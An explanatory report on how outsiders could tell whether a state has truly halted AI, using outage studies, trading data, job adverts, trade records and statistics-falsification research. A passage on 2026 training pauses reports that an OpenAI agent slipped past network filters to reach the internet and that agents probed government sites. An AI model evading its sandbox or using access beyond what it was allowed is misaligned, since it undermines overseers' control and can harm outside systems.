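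Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied American share trading during eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and averaged about two hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent of its usual level, and fell more for companies with fresh news and for those with more short-term institutional investors. The drop began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of information rather than to place orders.

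In *Generative AI and the stock market*, Chong reports Lin's comparison with power cuts. When 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers lose power, share turnover falls by 3 to 7 per cent on the first full day. The 10 per cent figure for ChatGPT outages is larger, but the two are not directly comparable, because the power cut left 99.5 per cent of customers with electricity, while a full ChatGPT outage affected all of its users at once.

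*When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, by the finance researcher Xiaoxue He (2026), examined private investors' trading in 2,340 American stocks during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. The study compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent during the outages. Their number of trades fell by 6.3 per cent, or about four fewer than the usual 65 per stock in each interval.

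The market also became calmer. Prices moved about 9 per cent less from moment to moment, and the part of that movement shared across the whole market fell by 27.5 per cent. Xiaoxue He attributes this to chatbots giving many investors much the same answer, which leads them to overreact together. Without a chatbot, their opinions differ more and their mistakes partly cancel out. Cheng and colleagues had also found that returns varied less during outages. An observer who expected the loss of AI to make markets more volatile would therefore have missed it.

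The effect was also much too small to detect in any one outage. Across 21 outages, the estimated fall in volume is about 2.3 times its standard error, the usual measure of statistical noise. If each outage contributed equally and independently, an estimate from a single one would be about 4.6 times as noisy, and the noise would be twice the size of the effect. A month-long halt would cover about 21 trading days, so a steady fall of 5 or 6 per cent might become clear by the end of it, provided that traders had not adapted and nothing else had moved the market.

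Investors could also have switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT failed, in which case both studies understate how much trading depends on AI in general. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic tried to address this problem in a March 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they collected outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and categorized those that hit several providers separately. They then compared how shares reacted to company news with and without an outage, using outages that continued past the close of trading. An outage at several providers is the closest thing in this research to an AI halt, because traders have fewer alternatives.

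### Four days without language models

Trading figures show that people did less of something but not what they did instead. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. All ten wrote at least five diary entries a day and gave an interview afterwards.

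An outside observer would not notice most of what they described. A graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. An undergraduate gave up organising information she would normally have given to a chatbot. The English teacher found that preparing materials took much longer than she expected. Participants in her position rearranged their schedules or worked overtime. Some asked other people for help, which they had avoided because they did not want to bother anyone, and a couple found this help better than the chatbot's. Several said they understood their own work more clearly.

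So people absorbed the loss by accepting worse work, doing less of it or working longer hours. None of this would show up as a service failure, though overtime would eventually cost an employer money. One participant waited, telling the researchers "I've been putting things off" and that she should get started now that the study was over. Waiting was sensible for four days, but nobody could do it for a year.

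A study of ten volunteers can't show how common these responses are, and it may have missed the people who would have struggled most. One participant said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI), failed at overlapping times. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in UTC and combine the companies' own records, as several outlets reported them.

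| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16, later for some models | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, resolved at 16:55 | A routing error |

Claude's website, its coding and office tools, and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach it went down, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Grok failed on the web, on phones and on the social network X. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok's outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes, the longest that any of the companies confirmed. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* counts 15 affected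 parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI had a fix in place after 34 minutes, but more errors followed. All three companies had problems from 14:43 to 16:16, about an hour and a half, although many users could still reach ChatGPT for at least part of that time.

Users complained about Google's Gemini as well, mostly within half an hour. Google didn't confirm a fault, and its public service history lists none for that day.

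None of the three companies linked its outage to the others. The Memphis failure clearly reached beyond Grok, since SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, as Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. But according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the big cloud and network providers Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare had reported no major incident at the time. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the services may share some dependency that their status pages don't show.

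Xinhua and CircleID describe people losing access but don't estimate lost output. Duke University's IT office kept staff and students informed into the afternoon, and Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) records OpenAI's services as fully restored at 2:33 p.m. local time, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had declared the problem over. Trading data should provide better evidence than these anecdotes. The New York exchanges opened at 13:30 UTC, just as Grok failed and minutes after Claude did, so Xiaoxue He's method of comparing five-minute intervals could show whether trading fell further with three services down than with one.

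Outsiders could see that the AI had failed that morning, but they could not see any resulting damage to the economy. Walker's report, which relied on a website that tracks outages, appeared less than an hour after ChatGPT's trouble began. The loss of a public chatbot is easy to see, but a government could cause it by halting only public AI services or by blocking the websites. The argument from disruption also requires evidence that losing AI stops loans from being made and delays ships, and the few hours of outage that Thursday were too short to test this.

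Other outages have lasted longer. On 23 July 2026, some users had trouble with ChatGPT and related services for almost seven hours, which OpenAI (2026) traced to failed network maintenance at a supplier. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' own uptime figures that ChatGPT had been down for about 8 hours in 90 days and Claude for about 13. Businesses that use these services have therefore had much more reason to prepare for an outage of a few hours than for one lasting a year.

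### More code, but not many more finished programs

We might get a rough idea of the effects of a longer loss by assuming it would reverse the gains from AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A team that made 100 changes to its code and published 10 releases a month before it had AI might make 280 changes and publish 13 releases with it. If losing AI exactly reversed those gains, the team's changes would fall by 64 per cent (1 − 1/2.8) and its releases by 23 per cent (1 − 1/1.3). The 180 per cent increase in changes is the top of the range, so the 64 per cent fall is too.

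The same team is therefore heavily dependent on AI when measured by changes, but only moderately dependent when measured by releases. Releases matter more to outsiders because they are what customers use, so an observer who could see only the changes would badly overestimate the harm. Even a 23 per cent fall in releases would take a while to hurt anyone, because last month's software still runs.

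However, the Italian ban gives some direct evidence against the assumption that losing AI exactly reverses the effects of gaining it. If that assumption held, people should have returned to normal when ChatGPT came back. Bonabi and colleagues found that newcomers had not fully recovered four weeks later. Users' reviews, bug reports and discussions hadn't fallen significantly during the ban, but rose to 9.6 per cent above their earlier level once it ended.

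The actual fall may well be larger than the calculated one. A team that has worked with AI for years may have forgotten how to do some things, or may have hired people who never learned. The junior developer in Oh and colleagues' study described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". The team may also have fewer members and more code to maintain than it used to. Losing AI would then leave it worse off than it was before adopting it.

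The fall could also be smaller. Programmers who suddenly lost capacity would presumably drop the least useful changes first and protect the releases that customers were waiting for. If much of the extra activity never led to anything people wanted, as the download figures weakly suggest, much of it could disappear without consequence. The 2023 results from Italy don't settle the matter. Releases there fell sharply and activity did not, which is the reverse of what the arithmetic predicts, but two days is too short a period to distinguish postponed releases from lost ones.

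Software is also an unusual product because people keep using it after it is made. When AI delivers a service directly, the service is disrupted as soon as the AI stops. If a call centre loses its AI, for example, callers find out that morning. Disruption should therefore appear soonest where AI deals with the public or runs something hour by hour. None of the studies of bans and outages measured that kind of work.

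### From a lost afternoon to a long halt

Scaling up the effects of a short outage won't give the effects of a long halt, because people can catch up after a short interruption. Suppose an office handles 100 requests in a 40-hour week and needs AI for 30 of them (the numbers are invented). A three-hour outage affects two or three requests, which the staff can finish before they go home. After four weeks without AI, the total is 120. If the staff can do half of those by hand in the time they have, there is a backlog of 60 requests, and it grows by 15 every week.

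Adaptation works in the other direction, but the quick recovery in Italy may not be an example of it. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 account, releases returned to normal after two days while people were looking for ways around the ban. That would show that Italians had regained access to ChatGPT rather than learned to work without it. In a full halt, domestic systems would be off for everybody, and a VPN would help only as long as some other country still offered a service. People would have to change how they worked, which takes longer than installing a VPN.

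The Italian ban also came early, when ChatGPT had been public for only four months and firms had had little time to build it into anything their customers relied on. A country that halted AI late, which seems most likely, would have much more to lose than Italy did.

How people respond also depends on whether they expect AI to return. During an outage everyone assumes the service will be back by evening, and Oh and colleagues' participants knew they had only four days to get through. People who expect AI to return will wait for it, and employers have no reason to hire in the meantime. If a government announced a halt with no end date, firms could no longer wait and would have to recruit and train people, raise their prices or give up some of their work. An observer would need to see those responses, which take months to show. An outage of a few hours ends before any of them can begin, and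 even Italy's ban ended after four weeks, about the time it takes to advertise a job and interview for it.

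## What an outside observer could measure

A government that claims to have shut down its AI also collects much of the data about its own economy. To observe the disruption, outsiders therefore need measurements that respond reasonably soon to the loss of AI and that the government can't simply rewrite.

An outside observer could look at services that run on AI, prices, work, and records kept in other countries. The table gives the likely effect of a full halt on each. No country has halted AI, so the directions and delays are estimates based on how such markets usually behave. They also assume that the society depends on AI.

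| What to measure | Effect of a full halt | How soon | Who holds the data | Can the halting state alter or withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbots | Stop answering | Minutes | Anyone who tries them | It can get the same result by blocking them |
| Waits at helplines, banks and visa offices | Longer | Hours to days | The people waiting, some of them foreign | Not from those people |
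| Ships queuing offshore | More, if ports use AI | Days to weeks | Ship-tracking firms, satellite operators | Hardly |
| Translation and other freelance rates, per page or task | Up | Weeks | Online marketplaces | Only on domestic sites |
| World price of renting computing power | Up or down | Days to weeks | Cloud companies | Only by changing what it buys or sells |
| Shares of firms that use or sell AI | Down | Minutes after the announcement | Stock exchanges | It can suspend trading at home |
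| Overtime | Up | Days | Employers, tax offices | Yes |
| Vacancies in customer service | Up | One to three months | Job sites | On domestic sites |
| Vacancies in software | Up or down | One to three months | Job sites | On domestic sites |
| Foreign firms' sales of substitutes for AI | Up | Weeks | Those firms, later their governments | No |
| Official output figures | Down | Months | The halting state | Yes |

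### Services that slow down

A decline in services that continue without AI is more useful evidence than the failure of a public chatbot, which a government can cause just by blocking its website. If a bank's AI used to answer its helpline in ten seconds and its clerks now take 25 minutes, any caller can time the wait. The observer could pay people to phone the same 50 firms each week and time the answers, but would have to start well before any halt to have earlier waits for comparison. Exporters with goods in customs and airlines with planes on the ground collect similar records for their own reasons.

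An observer could also look for service that is too fast for human staff. If a firm replies to a complicated complaint in four seconds, a clerk almost certainly didn't write the reply. A few hundred such replies a month after a supposed full halt would be strong evidence that the firm still had AI, though the observer would need to rule out that it was renting the AI from a country that hadn't halted. The absence of such replies would be weaker evidence that the halt was real, since a government that kept AI for its army would have no reason to let firms use it to answer complaints.

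Foreigners use only some of a country's services, and the government knows which ones, so it could put extra staff on the visa desk while its schools and tax offices struggled. A queue of ships is harder to hide, because ships broadcast their positions by radio and commercial firms collect the signals by satellite. But most office work that AI does leaves no backlog that outsiders can observe this way.

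### Prices that could move either way

The price of human work that replaces AI should rise if the observer measures it per unit of work, but workers' earnings may not. A translator who corrects AI drafts might finish 20 pages a day and charge €10 a page. Without AI she might finish six, and would have to charge about €33 a page to earn the same €200. Some customers would pay that and others would do without the translation, so the number of pages should fall and her daily earnings could go up or down.

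The price per page of translation may hardly change if customers can hire translators in countries that still have AI. An observer would do best to track prices for translation in a language that few people speak outside the country halting AI, or for work that has to be done on site.

The hourly price cloud companies charge for computing power is harder to interpret, because a halt removes both customers and chips from the market. If the world rents out 100 units of computing power, the halting state might supply 20 of them while its firms rent 30. After a full halt, supply would be 80 units and demand 70, so the price should fall. If the state's firms had rented only 10 units, demand would be 90 and the price should rise. If they had rented 20, even a genuine full halt might not change the price.

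The observer therefore has to estimate these quantities beforehand and write down which way it expects the price to move. If it decides afterwards that either a rise or a fall confirms the halt, any ordinary market swing will seem to confirm it, even if the halt is a sham.

### Share prices and the hydrogen bomb

Share prices react faster than almost anything else, and the economist Armen Alchian once used them to work out a military secret. Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) recounts that he wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, but a colleague who knew refused to tell him. Alchian looked up the producers of the likely metals, including lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, in a government yearbook, then asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. The Lithium Corporation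 of America's shares had shot up, while the others had barely moved. He circulated a paper about it, and within days the head of RAND told him to suppress the paper, which is now lost.

Newhard repeated the exercise with prices from the *Wall Street Journal*. Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 by 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb with lithium fuel. They reached their March high of $13.125 on the 23rd. Over the month they gained 28 per cent, while a thorium producer's shares gained almost 20 per cent and a beryllium producer's lost about 5 per cent. Lithium Corporation's shares gained 461 per cent over all of 1954, while none of the three other metal producers in Newhard's comparison gained more than 64 per cent. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) used more rigorous tests and confirmed Alchian's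 finding, though the results depended somewhat on which months counted as normal.

Alchian was right about lithium, but its role was less secret than the story suggests. On 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport. Demand for lithium was also growing for ordinary uses such as greases and ceramics, and the company's profits in the first half of 1954 were almost double those of a year earlier. Alchian's memory of the share prices doesn't match the record. He recalled a climb from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test, but the shares didn't reach $13 until three weeks after it.

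He also had an easier question to answer than an observer of a halt would, because he knew that the bomb existed and had to choose among a handful of metals. The first day's trading after a halt would mostly show whether investors believed the announcement.

Differences between companies' share prices over the following weeks could be more informative. Newhard suggests that foreign stock exchanges may reveal secret government activities that affect the profits of listed firms. In a public-only halt, the companies that supply chips, cooling and maintenance to the army's AI systems would keep earning money. If their shares recovered while those of other AI suppliers stayed low, an observer would have some reason to suspect that the army's systems were still running. This is one of the few economic measurements that could help distinguish a public-only halt from a full one.

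Watching share prices would work only if the suppliers were listed on an exchange and specialised enough for the secret work to affect their profits. Newhard left out Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont because they were so large and varied that their business in these metals would hardly have moved their shares. The same would be true of a giant cloud company with one secret contract. Traders would also need some knowledge of the secret work. Newhard thinks insiders may have been buying Lithium Corporation before the test, when American law did little to stop them.

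### Overtime and job adverts

Employers who lose AI are likely to ask their staff for longer hours, then bring in temporary workers, and only later advertise permanent jobs. The longer hours are the hardest for an observer to see, because overtime is recorded in company payrolls and tax records, which outsiders can't normally read. Job adverts come later but have to be public, because employers would struggle to recruit large numbers of people in secret. An observer can archive the adverts every day in case the government later orders a job site to delete them.

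Vacancies for call-centre staff should rise in a dependent society if employers expect the halt to last. Vacancies for programmers are harder to predict. A firm with 20 programmers who supervise AI agents might hire 30 more to keep its main products going, or it might cancel most of its projects and dismiss some of its programmers because they have no agents left to supervise. Firms that sold AI products would probably make these cuts.

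A halt could also cause a recession that reduces hiring everywhere. The observer can partly correct for this by comparing occupations, much as economists compared countries to study Italy's ChatGPT ban. If vacancies fell by 20 per cent for roofers and 5 per cent for call-centre staff, call-centre hiring would have held up 15 percentage points better than hiring in a trade where AI presumably did little of the work, as one would expect if call centres were replacing machines with people.

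The wording of job adverts could also help. Employers might start asking for night shifts or experience with paper files. If they were still asking for people to supervise AI agents two months after a full halt, the observer should investigate why.

### Japan's reactors and other countries' gas

Japan closed its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of March 2011 and had to import fuel to replace the lost electricity. Its reactors shut down one after another for maintenance and safety tests, and the last of the 54 stopped on 5 May 2012. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity on average since 1987 but supplied only 2 per cent in 2012, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report *Japan's fossil-fueled generation remains high because of continuing nuclear plant outages* (2013). Power companies made up much of the difference with liquefied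 natural gas (LNG), which arrives by tanker.

The change showed up in import data within weeks. According to Energia.gr's *Japan LNG Imports Surge, Thwart Hope Of Lower Prices* (2011), a private research firm, Waterborne, had reported by 17 May 2011 that Japan imported 6.65 million tonnes of LNG in April, 1.247 million tonnes (about 23 per cent) more than in April 2010. Official figures took about as long. Japan's finance ministry had released its May data by 20 June, according to CHEManager's *Japan May Crude, LNG Imports Jump On Nuclear Shutdowns* (2011).

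TradeWinds reported that Japan's LNG imports rose 12.2 per cent in 2011, while coal imports fell 5.1 per cent and oil imports fell 2.7 per cent, so an observer who watched only coal or oil would have been misled. The earthquake and the energy saving that followed had also changed how much power Japan used. Hosoe notes in *LNG's role in post-Fukushima Japanese energy policy* that total demand for electricity fell 4.7 per cent that year, yet power companies burned 20 per cent more LNG. Lower electricity demand combined with higher gas use points to a lost source of power much more clearly than the import figure alone.

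Exporters also had evidence, in order books that Japan's government could not have edited. Qatargas (2012) announced that it was supplying Japan with more than 20 million tonnes of LNG in the short term, up from the nine million it had announced a year earlier. In Russia, Sakhalin Energy disclosed that Japan had again asked for extra gas and that the company had raised its plant's capacity by 11 per cent to meet the demand (The Moscow Times, 2012).

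Some foreign records are less independent than they look. The Australian foreign ministry's *Australia’s Liquefied Natural Gas (LNG) exports, 2003-04 to 2013-14 and beyond* shows sales to Japan growing from 13.3 million tonnes in 2010 to 17.9 million in 2013. But Australia keeps the destinations of its LNG confidential, so the ministry took these numbers from the importing countries' data. They therefore can't independently confirm Japan's import statistics.

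Gas purchases could also have exposed a false shutdown of Japan's nuclear reactors. The EIA expected the return of five reactors to reduce the power sector's LNG imports by as much as 10 per cent (*Nuclear reactor restarts in Japan displacing LNG imports in 2019*, 2019). If Japan had announced that its reactors were off but kept them running, it would have bought too little fuel to generate the electricity it used without nuclear power. Similarly, a state that only pretended to halt AI would have little reason to pay for substitutes.

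Japan wasn't trying to hide anything, however, and it replaced its reactors with bulky fuel that it mostly had to import. A country that switches off AI would replace it mostly with its own people's work. It might buy some help from foreign call centres, translation agencies and software contractors, and those firms would notice a rush of orders within weeks. But services don't pass through customs, so government statisticians usually have to ask companies about them, and their figures could come much too late. An observer would do better to ask the companies directly, if they are willing to discuss their customers.

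Foreign customers of the halting state's AI companies may be even better placed to detect a breach. Suppose an insurer in a third country rents a claims-handling system from one of those companies. In a full halt, the system should stop working and the bills should stop. If the system still settles claims from servers in the halting state, the insurer has found a breach without studying the economy. A state that cheated carefully would cut off such customers, though it would lose the income from them.

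### Official statistics and night-time lights

The halting state's own figures would cover far more of the economy than foreign records do, but governments have been known to falsify theirs. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, measured how far autocracies overstate growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. He compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of brightness at night, which generally rises as an economy grows and which a statistics office can't alter.

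Martinez didn't assume that a given increase in light always means the same increase in output. He asked whether the relationship differed between democracies and autocracies. In simplified form, he estimated

ln(GDP) = a·ln(lights) + b·autocracy + c·autocracy·ln(lights) + country and year effects

where ln is the natural logarithm, which turns growth into percentages. The country and year effects remove lasting differences between countries and anything that affected all of them in the same year. The number of interest is c. If c is zero, an extra 10 per cent of light goes with the same reported growth everywhere. If it is positive, more autocratic governments report more growth for the same light. For instance (with invented numbers), 10 per cent more light might go with 3 per cent more reported GDP in a democracy and 4 per cent more in a dictatorship.

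Using data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly economic growth by about 35 per cent, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. At that rate, true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

This is indirect evidence, because growth could produce less light in autocracies for innocent reasons, such as a different mix of industries. In an early version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2018), Martinez checked for differences in industry, urbanisation and access to electricity, and none of them explained the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, in years of low growth and before elections. It appeared in the figures for investment and government spending, which rely on the government's own information, but not in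 those for private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can partly check. An observer of a halt should therefore trust a government's trade figures more than its figures for public services, although many of the failures would be in public services.

A halting state would rather look damaged, at least to foreigners, and one of Martinez's early results suggests that governments adjust their figures to what they stand to gain. Among poor countries that started out eligible for cheap World Bank loans and grants, autocracies apparently inflated their growth only after they had become too rich to qualify. This doesn't show that they invented losses while they were eligible, and a halting government would still want its own citizens to think that life was bearable. Since the observer can't know which audience the government had in mind, it can't correct the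 official figures by assuming that they are always too high.

An observer could use Martinez's approach of comparing a number the government controls with one it doesn't, but night-time lights on their own would be a poor test of an AI halt. A bank that loses its AI keeps its lights on, and Martinez's method finds an average exaggeration across many countries and years, not a false figure for one country last month. In the 2018 version, Martinez mentions another such comparison, a study by the economist Alberto Cavallo that used online retailers' prices to expose false inflation statistics in Argentina. For an AI halt, an observer could compare official reports of overwhelmed call centres with how long callers wait to get through.

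### When the government controls the press and the statistics

A government that controls its statistics office, newspapers, job sites and stock exchange can falsify or withhold most of the domestic evidence. Output, employment and overtime figures would be weak evidence, and domestic vacancies and share prices only slightly stronger. The observer would still have foreign companies' sales records, ship positions, prices on foreign marketplaces, the prices of shares that trade abroad, and foreigners' experience of using the country's services. The government can't fake these simply by entering false figures, but it could deliberately cause the disruption that they accurately reflect.

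They also cover only the parts of the economy that deal with foreigners. Those parts might be most of what matters in a country that depends on trade, like Singapore, but in a large country that trades little, they could leave out nearly every hospital, school and tax office. Severe failures there would probably still become known. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that "a catastrophe is hard to hide" even for a dictatorship, and gave Venezuela's economic crisis as an example. A moderate loss, such as hospital appointments that take three weeks to arrange instead of one, would be much easier to hide.

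A state that sincerely halted would need foreigners to believe figures that it could have falsified. It could let foreign statisticians visit its hospitals and let anyone copy the listings on its job sites. It could also adopt outside standards for its statistics before any halt. In Martinez's early results, the gap was absent among countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard, which sets rules for the quality and availability of official figures. The standard may not have caused this, since honest governments may be more willing to sign up. Even so, a state that had published reliable monthly figures for years, and kept publishing them through the halt, would give the observer a much better record of the weeks before and after.

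## Why a real halt may show too little

Even with unaltered records, an observer could see nothing unusual during a genuine halt. The argument's third premise requires disruption that stands out from everyday disturbances, but some halts take nothing away from users. When users do lose something, they may have substitutes, and the remaining loss may be smaller than the economy's normal ups and downs.

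### Pauses that take nothing from users

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the company's network filters and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, in the words of a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). (Tool use means letting a model do things like browse the web or run programs.) Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to pause to 25 September, so the wider pause probably lasted only about six days.

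OpenAI's statement didn't mention ChatGPT, and customers kept their existing services. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company afterwards resumed reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and internal use of its most advanced systems. OpenAI held its developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, during the pause.

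The company announced the restart only on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause was still on. Watching shops and offices would not have corrected the mistake, because the pause had not affected them.

An earlier pause was similar. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products went on, so most of that cost was invisible from outside. Two weeks later, Anthropic became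 the second leading laboratory to reveal a temporary pause in some of its training, as Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported. In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Users had never had the model, so withholding it didn't disrupt their work.

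Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. The delay did not take any service away from Claude's existing customers.

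A commenter on that post asked how anyone could tell this from a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and needed its chips for post-training anyway. From outside, a planned gap would look the same as a real sacrifice. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. That may be right, but the evidence would then come from an employee rather than from the economy.

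Investors' reaction didn't settle the question either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had been publicly traded for only 11 days, and Amodei's essay also covered legislation and other subjects, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, anyone who expected a developer's shares to fall when it slowed down would have been wrong.

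A training pause could even improve the services people use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In its illustration, the share going to this research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Customers would have about 2.7 times as much computing power, so an observer looking for economic damage might instead find faster replies and lower prices.

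Verifying these pauses requires evidence from inside the companies. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they divide their computing power, and they want independent auditors to verify the figures. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours evaluators who work within AI companies with "employee-like access".

### What people use instead

A halt that covers deployed AI deprives users of a tool, but the easiest replacement is often another AI. On 16 June 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 became unreliable in GitHub Copilot for 55 minutes, while Copilot's other models kept working. The next day, a faulty configuration removed most of Copilot's best chat models for 54 minutes. GitHub (2026) explained in its monthly report that customers could continue by choosing one of the remaining models.

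A halt that covered only the newest systems would probably cause little disruption, because older models can be nearly as good as new ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models a rule that would make companies wait 60 days before using a new model in their own research. The modelled delay to superintelligence was only about four months, because researchers carried on with the best model already in service, which was only slightly behind.

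A broader halt leaves users with fewer options, but rarely with none. The table gives rough estimates of how six of these options would change the disruption.

| Substitute or preparation | When it starts to help | Effect on the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models run locally | Hours if already installed, otherwise weeks | Ends it early for firms that have them |
| Foreign AI services | Hours to days | Ends it early, unless other countries halt too |
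| Older software | Hours to weeks | Turns failures into slower or worse service |
| Returning staff | Weeks to months | Shrinks it a little each week |
| Stockpiled work | At once, until it runs out | Delays it by a different amount in each firm |
| Advance notice | Before the halt | Moves part of it to before the official date |

Anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A government can order AI companies to switch off their servers in an afternoon, but it would struggle to find every copy on private machines. If the promise covers only the companies' services, many offices could still be using AI legally after a full halt. A bank that already runs an open-weight model as a backup might lose an hour switching over, while a bank without one would first have to buy the hardware and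 test the model.

Foreign services are quicker to adopt, as Italians' interest in VPNs during the ChatGPT ban suggested. A firm whose software already works with several AI suppliers may only have to change a setting to switch.

Going back to older software prevents the most visible failures but lowers quality. Suppose a bank used AI to assess every loan application in detail. Without it, the bank might go back to a fixed rule, such as lending to anyone who earns at least four times the yearly repayments. Applicants would still get an answer the same day. The bank would make worse decisions, but the resulting bad debts would show up over the next year or two, long after the observer needed to know whether the AI was off.

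Staff who did the work before AI took it over can make up for its loss within weeks if they are still available. The call centre in the earlier example receives 10,000 calls a day and leaves 3,000 unanswered when it loses its AI. If it brings back ten former clerks every week, and each can handle 60 calls a day, each new group answers another 600 calls a day. The number of unanswered calls falls from 3,000 a day in the first week to 600 in the fifth and zero in the sixth. Someone who phoned in the first week would notice the disruption immediately, but a statistic for the whole 13-week quarter would show an average of only about 7 per cent of calls unanswered.

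Firms can also keep selling work they finished before the halt. A publisher may have three months of translated manuals ready to print, and a software company may have its next two releases ready. Phone calls can't be answered in advance, so stockpiles hide the disruption most in industries that sell things people can make ahead of time.

Suppose an industry would lose 10 per cent of its output if every firm felt the loss of AI at once. The firms' stocks of finished work last between zero and ten weeks, spread evenly, so a tenth of the firms run out each week and the industry's loss grows by one percentage point a week. If all the firms replace the AI with staff after four weeks, the loss reaches 4 per cent and then disappears. It averages 2 per cent over those four weeks, and firms with more than four weeks of stock lose no output.

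Advance notice gives firms time to make these preparations, whether or not their government tells them to. It also removes the sharp starting date that makes a halt easier to study than a gradual change. Suppose an office normally handles 100 requests a week, uses overtime to handle 110 a week in the month before a halt, and then handles 95. An observer comparing the weeks just before and after the halt would see a fall of about 14 per cent, although the office is only 5 per cent below normal. If customers had rushed to send their requests early, fewer would remain to be sent afterwards, and even a badly weakened office might have no queue. The observer should use a baseline from before anyone knew about the halt, but it may be hard to find out when that was if the government warned important firms privately.

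### Ordinary failures and a moving normal

Any remaining disruption has to stand out from ordinary failures, and AI services fail often. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analysed problems that American users reported on its Downdetector site. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

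On these figures Claude was badly disrupted on 43 per cent of days, but that probably exaggerates how unreliable it was. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, when it had far fewer users. If Ookla used the median for the whole period, those months would have lowered it, and an ordinary day later, with many more users, could more easily exceed ten times the median. ChatGPT's typical daily reports, by contrast, fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026. An observer who used last year's figures as a baseline could therefore set it too low or too high.

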